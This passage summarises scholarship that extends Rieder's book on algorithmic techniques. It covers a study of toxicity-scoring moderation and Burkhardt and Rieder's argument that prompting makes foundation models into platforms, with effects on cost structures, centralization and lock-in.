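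The two positions are compatible. Interviews can show who decided what "toxic" should mean and how a team tested its model, while knowledge of the techniques helps a researcher understand the answers. Rieder and Skop concluded that the usual contrast between human and machine moderation is misleading, because working systems combine the two. A website that uses the scores must still decide, for example, whether to delete a comment automatically or send it to a moderator. The article is in effect a study of what the book calls orchestration, and it provides detail about one organization that the book's historical method could not.

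In *Foundation models are platform models*, Sarah Burkhardt and Rieder (2024) apply the book's central term, "algorithmic technique", to prompting, which means directing a model through written instructions. The article is about foundation models, the very large models behind systems such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. They argue that prompting makes these models programmable, so that other people can build on them as platforms.

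To sort customer complaints with a Bayes classifier, an earlier method, a shop would collect old complaints, have somebody label them, and train a small model that it could run on its own computer. With a foundation model, an employee can describe the categories in a paragraph, start sorting at once, and then ask the same model to translate the replies.

Burkhardt and Rieder connect this convenience to political economy under three headings: deep user interactions, reordered cost structures, and centralization and lock-in. The shop no longer pays to build a classifier, but if it uses a company's online model, it typically pays for each use and sends its customers' complaints to that company. Its instructions may also work differently after the company updates the model. They conclude that foundation models and prompting further strengthen the largest technology companies' hold on computing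 and on many other industries.

The article gives more weight than the book did to the resources that individual developers lack. Anyone can learn to write a prompt or look up Quicksort, but a programmer can run Quicksort without anybody's permission, while prompting needs a foundation model, which very few organizations can afford to train. Knowing how to prompt therefore gives users less independence than knowing the techniques in most of the book's examples. A 2024 conference panel that included Rieder, *The Political Economy of AI as Platform*, also dealt with the infrastructure and power of the AI industry.

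Foundation models also complicate Rieder's idea of an interested reading of reality. The payday lender in the book chooses its goal before it trains its model, but the developer of a foundation model trains it before the shop has any complaints to sort. The shop states its goal only in the prompt, after the developer has chosen the training data and adjusted the model to prefer some kinds of answer over others. The sorted complaints then reflect the interests of both companies, though the shop can see only its own instructions.
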